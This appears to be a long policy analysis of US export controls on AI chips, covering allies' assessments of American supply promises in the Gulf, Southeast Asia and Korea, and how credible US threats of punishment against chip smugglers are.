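Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, measure this effect for Chinese exports to the United States. Since 1980, China had received the low tariffs that the United States gives most trading partners, but the United States had to renew China's access to them every year, and Congress considered revoking it throughout the 1990s. In 2000 the average tariff was 4%, and without renewal it would have risen to 31%. The United States made the access permanent when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so the threat largely disappeared while tariffs on Chinese exports changed little.

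Without renewal, tariffs would have risen only slightly on some products and to prohibitive levels on others. Handley and Limão therefore compare the growth in American imports from China across detailed product categories between 2000 and 2005. Once the threat was gone, imports grew faster in the categories that had faced larger potential tariff increases, as expected if uncertainty had held exports back. Using a model of firms' decisions to start exporting, Handley and Limão attribute more than a third of China's export growth in those years to the removal of the threat. They estimate that American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

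China also cut its own tariffs on parts and materials at the same time, which lowered its exporters' costs, and Amiti, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *How Did China's WTO Entry Affect U.S. Prices?*, give those cuts much of the credit. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, argue that some of the growth after 2001 was a slow response to the lower tariffs of 1980. The products with the largest threatened increases were also those whose tariffs had fallen most in 1980, so they could have kept growing faster for that reason alone. The share of more than a third could therefore be too high, although the direction of the effect is plausible.

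A data-centre owner who depends on licences tied to individual purchase orders faces much the same investment decision as a Chinese exporter did before 2001, except that the threat comes from the seller's government. Samsung and SK Hynix have been in a similar position since their move to annual licences. Even if officials renew every licence, the two companies have less reason to invest in their Chinese factories, an effect that a record of past cut-offs would not show.

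### Does backing down invite defiance?

American officials often argue that they must carry out a threat because others are watching, but political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether backing down makes observers doubt later threats.

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, doubts that an adversary who sees a state back down will expect it to do so again. He argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances. An adversary welcomes a retreat, so it will probably attribute the retreat to circumstances. Mercer finds support for this in a series of European crises before the First World War.

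By Mercer's reasoning, an ally that loses its supply will tend to blame the supplier's character, because it dislikes the decision. A government that breaks a promise would therefore seem unreliable to its allies, even though it could drop a threat without seeming weak to its adversaries. The Japanese reaction to the soybean embargo fits that prediction.

In *Calculating Credibility*, Press (2005) tests whether leaders judge a threat by whether the other side kept its word before, or by whether it now has the power to act and enough at stake to do so. Press read records of what leaders said privately in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and found that they talked mostly about power and interests. The Soviet leader Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials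 kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, respond that studies of crises miss much of reputation's effect, because governments with strong reputations face fewer challenges in the first place. They compare many countries over time, including those that nobody challenged, and find that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new military disputes. They also argue that observers learn a government's interests partly from its past behaviour, so evidence that leaders discuss interests does not show that they ignore the past.

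A defender of Press could reply that weak countries both back down and attract challenges, so challenges would tend to follow retreats even if nobody remembered the retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjust for measures of military power, but they cannot fully observe how much each side cares about an issue.

Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, studies a closer parallel to export controls, American threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000. Targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down when another target resisted, and more likely if it had imposed the sanctions. This is the best evidence that smugglers and their customers watch how Washington treats others. But Washington chooses which threats to carry out. If it drops the expensive ones, a later target that would also be expensive to punish has reason to resist regardless of how Washington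 treated earlier targets.

An experiment avoids that difficulty by letting researchers vary each fact separately. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) described pairs of countries in a dispute to members of the American public and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Respondents gave weight to military strength and the stakes, as Press would expect, but also to past behaviour. However, an invented dispute is easier to judge than a real one, and few respondents had ever had to make such a decision.

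The two sides are easier to reconcile if how much an observer learns from a retreat depends on why the government retreated. Suppose a smuggler thinks it equally likely that Washington is firm or soft. A firm government carries out 90% of cheap threats and a soft one carries out 30%. If Washington drops a cheap threat, the chance that it is firm falls from 50% to 12.5%, since

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

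Some threats would hurt the government making them so much that even a firm government would carry them out only 35% of the time, and a soft one 30% of the time. Dropping such a threat lowers the estimated chance that the government is firm only to about 48%.

By this reasoning, the suspension of the affiliates rule in November 2025 gives a small trading company little hope. Washington suspended the rule amid negotiations with Beijing, which could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth magnets. A small trader has no such leverage. A large Chinese company with government backing could be more hopeful, especially if it remembers how ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, escaped a supply ban in 2018.

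### How far the cases carry over to AI chips

Grain buyers could punish Washington within months because other countries had grain to sell. Buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives to American designs, and building one takes years. Urenco was 13 years old by the time the American share of enrichment had fallen to 60%, and Brazil first exported more soybeans than the United States in 2013, forty years after the embargo. A loss that far off hardly restrains officials who may soon leave office. Suppose the ally in the supply game has to keep buying for ten rounds before a rival supplier is ready. With an effective discount factor of 0.76, losing the ally after that reduces Washington's payoff by only about 5 in present value, while breaking the promise gains it 50 immediately.

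The fact that customers have not left is therefore poor evidence that recent reversals have done no harm. A later loss of market share would not prove that the reversals caused it either, because China was subsidising its chip industry long before the controls of October 2022, just as Brazil was supporting soybean farmers before 1973.

Chips also lose their value faster than the goods in the older cases. Neff and Jacoby calculated that most major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing their uranium supply, because fuel takes so long to process and utilities held large stocks. A data centre also keeps running when deliveries stop, but its owner falls behind competitors with newer chips, and any stockpiled chips become outdated. The owner therefore has to buy each new generation. This exposes it to new demands more often but also gives it regular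 chances to choose another supplier, so Washington's hold over it is strongest just after a purchase.

Access to a model or to rented computing power can stop much faster. Carter's officials had to stop grain from being loaded, and Reagan's had to pursue factories in several countries, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to act on the letter of June 2026. Officials can restore access almost as quickly, so a short cut-off is easier to try. But a software company can also often move to another developer's model in weeks, so Washington could lose customers for American models much sooner than customers for American chips.

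## Judge a promise of supply to an ally

An allied ministry or data-centre investor usually has to decide whether one particular promise justifies signing for a building, a power connection and a loan, rather than whether to trust Washington in general. Because buyers cannot easily punish a dominant chip supplier, limiting what they could lose is safer than relying on Washington's concern for its reputation.

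1. Write down what Washington promised: the quantity, the date, the recipient and the document. Record announced, licensed and delivered chips separately.
2. Estimate the loss if supply stopped just after construction ended, and the smaller but likelier loss if licences came late.
3. List what Washington could ask for once the ally had spent the money, who there wants it, and what Americans would lose if supply stopped.
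4. Price the alternatives, including waiting, renting from an American operator, and a building that other suppliers' chips would fit.

In an invented example, an investor spends $400 million on a building and its power supply and plans to spend another $1.2 billion on chips. BIS wants to see a purchase order with the licence application, so the order needs a clause that cancels it if BIS does not grant the licence. With that clause, a refusal puts only the $400 million at risk. If the building and power supply would be worth $250 million for other uses, the investor loses $150 million.

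A delay costs less than a refusal: at 8% interest, waiting 188 days on $400 million costs about $16.5 million, plus lost rent. The investor could also spend an extra $20 million on power and cooling that suit other suppliers' hardware. If that raised the building's fallback value from $250 million to $370 million, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a refusal was above one in six (20/120). It would also weaken any threat by Washington to refuse a license, as in the supply game.

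A ministry has to add up these exposures across the country because each investor will ignore the bargaining power its own project gives away.

### The Gulf: announced, licensed, delivered

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies with data centres there. That figure came from people familiar with the talks, not from a published agreement. Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would buy 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

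In return, the Emirates pledged to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. They had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. Matching investment can act as a bond for good behaviour, but in May 2025 the Emirates had only promised it.

American operators began receiving licences first, in September. On 19 November 2025, 188 days after the Abu Dhabi announcement, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. That amount was about a third of G42's supply for one year at the reported rate, and nearly twice Humain's first order but a small part of its five-year plan.

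A licence is still only permission to ship. In November 2025, Microsoft gave one of the few public counts of chips in place. It said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and licences for another 60,400. It also reported spending $7.3 billion there from 2023 to the end of 2025. The count is now a year old, and it does not show how many chips reached G42 or Humain.

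The US government has some reason to keep its promise to the Emirates, because American companies were to run about four-fifths of the planned chips. If officials stopped those shipments to win a concession from the Emirati government, they would also leave American companies' data centres without chips. G42's share, the remaining fifth, lacks this protection, and so does Humain's order. The Gulf states also rely on the United States for arms and security, which the US government can threaten to withhold as well.

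The alternatives are poor, partly because of American policy. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Ascend AI chips from China's Huawei could break American export rules. A Gulf buyer that switched to Huawei would therefore get slower chips and risk American penalties. Renting from an American operator in the same country is safer but leaves the government with less control.

The Gulf is also the strongest argument for discretion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given each of these countries a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. Even if each GB300 counted only as much as the weaker B200, about 36,000 TPP, G42's licence for 35,000 of them would come to 1.26 billion TPP, about 60% more than the quota for the whole country. The rule would have let approved operators exceed the quota, but G42 and Humain would first have had to win that approval.

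An investor who needs chips by a known date might still prefer a small quota to a large licence that may come six months late. But an investor who planned around the Diffusion Rule's quotas would have been no safer, because BIS soon dropped the rule.

### Singapore and Malaysia: cooperation without a promised quantity

Singapore and Malaysia had both helped the United States with export controls before the interim rule of November 2026. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Singapore let BIS officers inspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. That December, Singapore joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI. Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and in a trade agreement signed with the United States that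 October, it agreed to align with American export controls.

None of these steps set a quantity of chips that Washington would license in return, so strictly speaking it did not break a promise of supply when it imposed a licence requirement on both countries. It did disappoint an expectation that cooperation would protect their access.

Singapore has less to lose than it seems from the trade figures. Tham reports that the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but that only 1% of the chips are used there, because most go straight to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage without this trade and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres at home.

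Malaysia has much more at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

Some of that money does not depend on the new licences. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the country requirement, so Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia is much safer than a similar one owned by a Malaysian company. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favours American cloud companies.

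Local operators with Chinese tenants need licences for new chips and may lose the customers who were going to pay for those chips. This affects many operators, because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). An investor in Malaysia should therefore check who owns a data centre and who rents it before applying any national figure.

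Supply stopped before officials had time to decide many applications. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays this and adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Singapore's deputy prime minister said the next day that his government had not confirmed the report. An exporter facing penalties may stop deliveries that BIS would have allowed, which leaves the buyer without servers just as a licence refusal would.

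#### What Singapore asked for and received

Singapore asked for "trusted access", a phrase its digital minister, Josephine Teo, used on 17 November to mean that legitimate businesses should continue to get critical AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements.

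In exchange, Singapore offered to help American officials carry out checks in the country, which Prime Minister Wong distinguished from enforcing American law himself. The reporter Wong (2026) writes in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement in Singapore.

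The US replied warmly in public. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology", AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports. He also wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted data centres and was "very impressed" with its cooperation, according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026).

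An investor should give Helberg's statement little weight for now. He works for the State Department, but BIS issues the licences. He also did not say what makes an entity trustworthy or by when one would receive chips. A published set of conditions with a deadline for each decision would deserve more weight than his praise, as would a first licence for a Singaporean company with no American parent.

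#### What Malaysia accepted and refused

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply with the rule, which he said would give investors "clear direction". He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants there had re-exported chips illegally.

By 1 December he was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the controls (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Singapore's Prime Minister Wong made a similar complaint, saying that his country had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming". In the supply game, an ally could guard its chips if it chose to. In practice it may need information that only Washington or the exporters have, and officials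 could mistake its ignorance for tolerance of smuggling.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He refused any limit on Chinese or other foreign companies wanting to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had told President Trump this in Manila and said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

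That condition concerns chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November rule is meant to stop data centres from passing computing power to China. If Anwar described the condition correctly, Washington is negotiating about trade while it decides on licences. On 6 December he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said Malaysia was "still negotiating". Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he was also seeking a common position with Singapore and other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

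A common position would make it harder for Washington to settle with each country in turn. But Singapore has a stronger record with American officials and uses few of the chips it buys, so it may do better alone. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was "prepared" for the rule and would scrutinise data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was still reviewing the rule.

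#### Hold-up or a response to smuggling?

The Malaysian case looks like hold-up in several ways. Investors had already built, the Malaysian government had cooperated, and Washington changed the terms with three days' notice and then discussed a trade condition. But there is evidence of diversion too. Ang reports allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Indonesian officials inspected the office of its local subsidiary and found server racks with no AI chips. A government that believed these allegations would have reason to tighten controls on the region even if it wanted nothing else from Malaysia.

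BIS's licensing decisions should help to separate the two explanations. If BIS soon approves chips for Malaysian operators with no Chinese tenants and good security, the aim was probably to stop diversion. If their applications wait until the trade talks end, the hold-up explanation becomes more likely. Both explanations could also be partly true, since officials can adopt a rule for security reasons and later find it useful in a negotiation.

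### South Korea: from standing permission to annual licences

South Korea's case concerns factory equipment, not AI chips. Samsung and SK hynix use American machines to make memory chips in China, and in October 2023 BIS gave their factories there an open-ended authorisation to receive such machines. On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the authorisation at the end of the year, 124 days later.

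BIS argued that the permission gave foreign-owned factories an advantage over American companies. It intended to license equipment that kept the existing factories running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 licence applications a year. At the end of December officials approved shipments for 2026, so the factories did not lose their supply when the old permission ended.

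The Korean companies had a published authorisation, which was stronger than the announcements the Gulf buyers had. It was described as "open-ended", but that meant only that it had no expiry date. BIS could still withdraw it after it was too late for the companies to move their factories.

Korea has some bargaining power that a Malaysian data-centre owner lacks, because Samsung and SK hynix are two of the three main makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A serious dispute could slow Nvidia's production, which may help explain why officials moved to annual approvals instead of cutting the factories off.

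Annual licences still change what the companies can sensibly buy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine costs 100 and earns 30 a year for five years, but only while the factory can get American parts and service. If the first year's licence is in hand and each later year depends on a renewal with probability r, the machine's expected income is

30 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴).

This comes to about 123 if r is 0.9 and about 92 if r is 0.75. Buying the machine makes sense only if the company thinks the yearly chance of renewal is at least about 80%, even before it counts interest. A five-year licence that officials could not revoke would remove the renewal risk.

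The United States has a reasonable case. It wants less advanced chip-making in China, whoever owns the factory, and a standing permission works against that aim. Annual licences let the companies protect what they have already built but discourage new investment, so part of the harm to them is intended. Still, an ally judging future promises can see from this that a written exemption for existing factories can become permission granted one year at a time.

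The Korean government and Korean companies kept buying American technology. On 31 October 2025, two months after BIS announced the withdrawal, Nvidia and South Korea announced plans to supply more than 260,000 Nvidia chips to the government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. This is evidence against a general flight from American suppliers but, as in the supply game, weaker evidence of trust.

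### How to tell whether hedging is real

Hedging means giving something up now to depend less on Washington later. A minister's speech about technological independence requires almost no sacrifice, and officials may make it mainly to improve their position in the next negotiation. In May 2025, for example, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later, so it would have been a mistake to count the announcement as an order.

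The same caution applies to the June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models. The shutdown affected customers in allied countries regardless of how much their governments had cooperated, so those governments had good reason to object. But most governments can't run a tender in eighteen days, so few could have backed their protests with a new contract in that period. Stronger evidence would come from the next contract renewals, if ministries paid for a second supplier or kept another model ready to run on their own computers.

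For chips, orders are the clearest sign of whether an ally trusts the promise. A small purchase from another supplier may only be a trial, so an analyst should look at that supplier's share of the buyer's new computing power over several years and at whether the buyer has also paid to adapt its software to the supplier's chips. A fall in purchases from Nvidia is ambiguous. In Southeast Asia since November, it could simply mean that exporters lack licences.

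Domestic chip programmes take longer to assess. Many governments support local designers to create jobs, and some programmes began before the recent reversals in American policy. The test is whether the chips reach production and sell without a subsidy. Even a country that succeeds may remain exposed to American controls. Garcia Herrero notes that under the new rule chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung need an American licence to make chips designed in the four Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian design would therefore still need American approval unless a factory outside the reach of the rule could make it.

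Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, protect against a different risk. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it if Washington cuts off access to an American service, though it will usually still need American chips to run it. A country may also choose such a model for other reasons. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its regional language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on American models. Qwen's ability in Southeast Asian languages is enough to explain the change, which came seven months before the June letter.

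The best evidence so far that anyone is taking the risk into account comes from banks. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that lenders increasingly want borrowers to prove they hold American licences before they draw on loans to buy chips. It puts the region's data-centre lending boom at $48 billion. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal. If all four loans are part of the $48 billion, they make up about a sixth of it.

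These clauses shift risk as well as measuring it. A bank that releases money for chips only after it sees a licence won't lose that part of the loan if the licence is refused. The owner still has to pay for the land, the building and the power connection, and may owe compensation to customers who were expecting computing power. Owners can pass some of this risk to customers by allowing for licence delays in their contracts, but a customer who accepts that will want a lower price.

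The bank evidence has two possible explanations. The delayed loans were for operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so lenders may expect the rule to work as intended and deprive those operators of their best customers. That would be a judgement about Chinese demand and would not imply distrust of American promises. But AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks are also weighing the possibility that some AI infrastructure companies in Asia will not get the licences they need. To find out which concern dominates, an analyst could compare the loan terms for two similar data centres with no Chinese tenants, one owned by an American company and one by a local company. If the local owner pays more or has to show a licence first, the difference is a rough measure of how lenders view its dependence on US discretion over licences.

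## Judge a threat against a violator

Lenders and data-centre owners in Asia worry that Washington will withhold chips from companies that have followed the rules. Smugglers have to judge whether it will punish violations, and the record since 2025 gives some of them reason to hope it won't.

### What has to outweigh the gain

A threat deters someone who cares only about money if

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × penalty > gain.

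The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a smuggler can earn 50 by diverting a batch of chips, the penalty is 200, and the authorities detect half of all violations. The expected penalty is 100 times the chance of punishment after detection, so to deter the smuggler, officials must punish at least half of the violators they detect.

Because the terms are multiplied, raising one cannot always make up for a low value of another. If officials punish only a fifth of the violators they detect, the expected penalty is just 40 even when they detect every violator, and smuggling is still profitable.

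Delay weakens the threat too. At 8% interest, a penalty of 200 that arrives four years after the offence is worth about 147 when the smuggler decides. Officials would then have to punish 68% of detected violators instead of half.

### Why officials let violators go

Once chips have been smuggled, punishing the smuggler costs American firms sales and may bring retaliation from Beijing. The penalty may deter other smugglers, but that benefit would come later, perhaps when different officials are in charge.

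Suppose punishing a violator lowers Washington's payoff by 30 now but prevents violations that would lower it by 10 in every later round. At the supply game's effective discount factor of 0.76, preventing those violations is worth about 32, so officials punish. At 0.665, the factor for officials who are more likely to leave soon, it is worth only about 20, so they let the violator go. Officials who expect a short time in office are therefore more tempted both to break a promise to an ally and to drop a threat against a smuggler.

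### A threat also needs a promise

Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener expects to be safe after stopping.

This matters most when the penalty is the loss of future supply. Suppose American supply is worth 16 a year to a company. At 8% interest, secure supply is worth 16/0.08 = 200. If even a company that obeys every rule has a 5% chance each year of losing its supply permanently, its future supply is worth only 16 × 0.95/0.13, or about 117, so it has less to lose by smuggling. With half of all violations going undetected, officials would have to punish about 86% of detected violators to deter it. If the yearly chance is 10%, supply is worth 80, and even punishing every detected violator would not be enough.

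The licence requirement that BIS imposed on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026 covers careful and careless local operators alike. BIS could restore the distinction between them by quickly approving licences for the careful ones. If careful operators wait as long as everyone else, they will see little reward for having guarded their chips.

### How much the authorities detect

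Estimates of smuggling are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion.

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". That total seems large beside $3.5 billion, but the two figures can't be used to calculate the chance of detection, because the charges may cover several years and one very large case could account for most of the total. The chance is probably higher for a billion-dollar operation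 than for someone moving a few dozen chips.

Some of the alleged methods would defeat a casual inspection. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, though the charges have not been proven. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report the allegation that the scheme replaced equipment already shipped to China with non-working replicas of servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

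BIS has few people to do such checks. As recently as 2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. The bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reported from the July 2026 hearing. Its total request for fiscal 2027 is $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave a gap, and they recommend relying more on exporters and private auditors.

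Both more money and technical checks on where chips are would mainly raise the chance of detection. They would do less about violators officials already know of and have chosen not to punish.

### Who gets punished

Companies with business in the United States have paid large settlements. The table lists three from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, excluding anything the companies paid to the Justice Department.

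| Company | Illegal exports | Value | Penalty paid or owed to BIS | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university, from 2015 | $45 million | $95 million, July 2025 | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making machines for a listed Chinese company, 2021–22 | $126 million | $252 million, February 2026 | 2.0 |
| Bosch | Sensors and software for Huawei, 2020–24 | $72 million | $36 million, June 2026 | 0.5 |

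BIS described the Applied Materials penalty, twice the value of the goods, as the legal maximum. If a violator's profit is a quarter of a shipment's value, a penalty of that size deters when the overall chance of punishment exceeds 12.5%. At Bosch's penalty level, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Bosch got better terms partly because it reported itself and cooperated. Such discounts reduce each penalty but encourage other companies to confess, which saves BIS the work of detecting their violations.

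The Commerce and Justice departments also report an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration but give no totals. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, while the three settlements in the table total $383 million. Unless far larger penalties followed in the second half of 2026, the departments must be comparing something other than totals, so the figure is of little use for estimating deterrence.

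A fine is less of a threat to a shell company with no assets in the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but arresting a smuggler abroad usually requires an indictment, extradition and a cooperative foreign government. People within reach of American courts face a much greater threat. In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after prosecutors accused them of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors made the case public on 8 December, the day President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Smuggling remained a crime, but a would-be smuggler could now expect that a chip banned from export this year might be legal to export the next.

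#### The silence of the Entity List

For a foreign buyer, the penalty that matters most is usually being put on the Entity List. On 8 October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 26 organisations and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). By 17 July 2026, when S&P Global reported on the hearing, BIS had gone 282 days without another addition. Between 2018 and 2024 it had added names every 35 days on average, as Koren and Spicher calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). At that pace, BIS would have made about eight rounds of additions in 282 days.

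BIS still had candidates for the Entity List. In June Reuters reported that an interdepartmental committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. Unnamed sources in the report, which Malay Mail carried as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), attributed the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. One source said officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities but had not listed them. BIS replied that it used the list and other tools daily against "bad actors".

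If the sources are right, for most of a year a Chinese company caught in a violation had almost no chance of being listed. The freeze also helped companies with no influence in Beijing, such as small traders that could not have bargained for a reprieve, because officials stopped listing almost everyone.

The list matters for fines too. Koren and Spicher count seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, six for violations involving listed companies. Sales to a company that BIS has not listed may break no rule, so a frozen list eventually leaves investigators with fewer violations to find. BIS also has to update the list when smugglers change names. It listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself.

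Prosecutions continued while the listings stopped. One possible reason is that prosecutors are rewarded for convictions and do not have to manage trade talks with China, whereas the Commerce Department has to deal with much of the diplomatic fallout from a listing.

### Two punishments that Washington traded

#### ZTE, 2018

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran, and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on American supplies but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, although it had paid them full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE depended on American parts and announced within four weeks that it had stopped its main operations.

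On 13 May President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business "fast", because China was losing too many jobs. The next day he linked the case to the larger trade deal the two countries were negotiating. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days. The Senate voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defence bill.

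ZTE's punishment, a $1 billion fine and three months without supplies, would deter most companies. But the ban ended when it did partly because ZTE was important to the Chinese government.

#### The affiliates rule, 2025 to 2027

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed organisations. It said this closed "a significant loophole" (*Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). Koren and Spicher estimate that the change added about 20,000 companies in China alone.

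Beijing retaliated on 9 October by announcing much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, each for a year. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register, the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted.

On 5 November 2026 BIS filed a short notice extending the suspension to 10 January 2027, without public consultation or a stated reason. On 9 November China's commerce ministry announced matching extensions, which it linked to trade talks held in New York and Washington that September. It suspended export controls on 16 American organisations for two more months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), along with separate measures against 11 others on its "unreliable entity list"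 (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026).

By 10 January the rule will have been suspended for 426 days, more than ten times as long as it was in force. The automatic return was a weak commitment device because BIS could cancel it by filing a notice. But it at least gave outsiders a date on which officials had to reveal whether they would let the rule return, and the shorter extension will soon give them another.

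### Megaspeed

What the authorities have alleged about Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, is narrower than much of the press coverage.

According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into potential export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list. During their inspection that month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without alleging that any had, and announced no charges.

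On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations were still going on when BIS listed Megaspeed.

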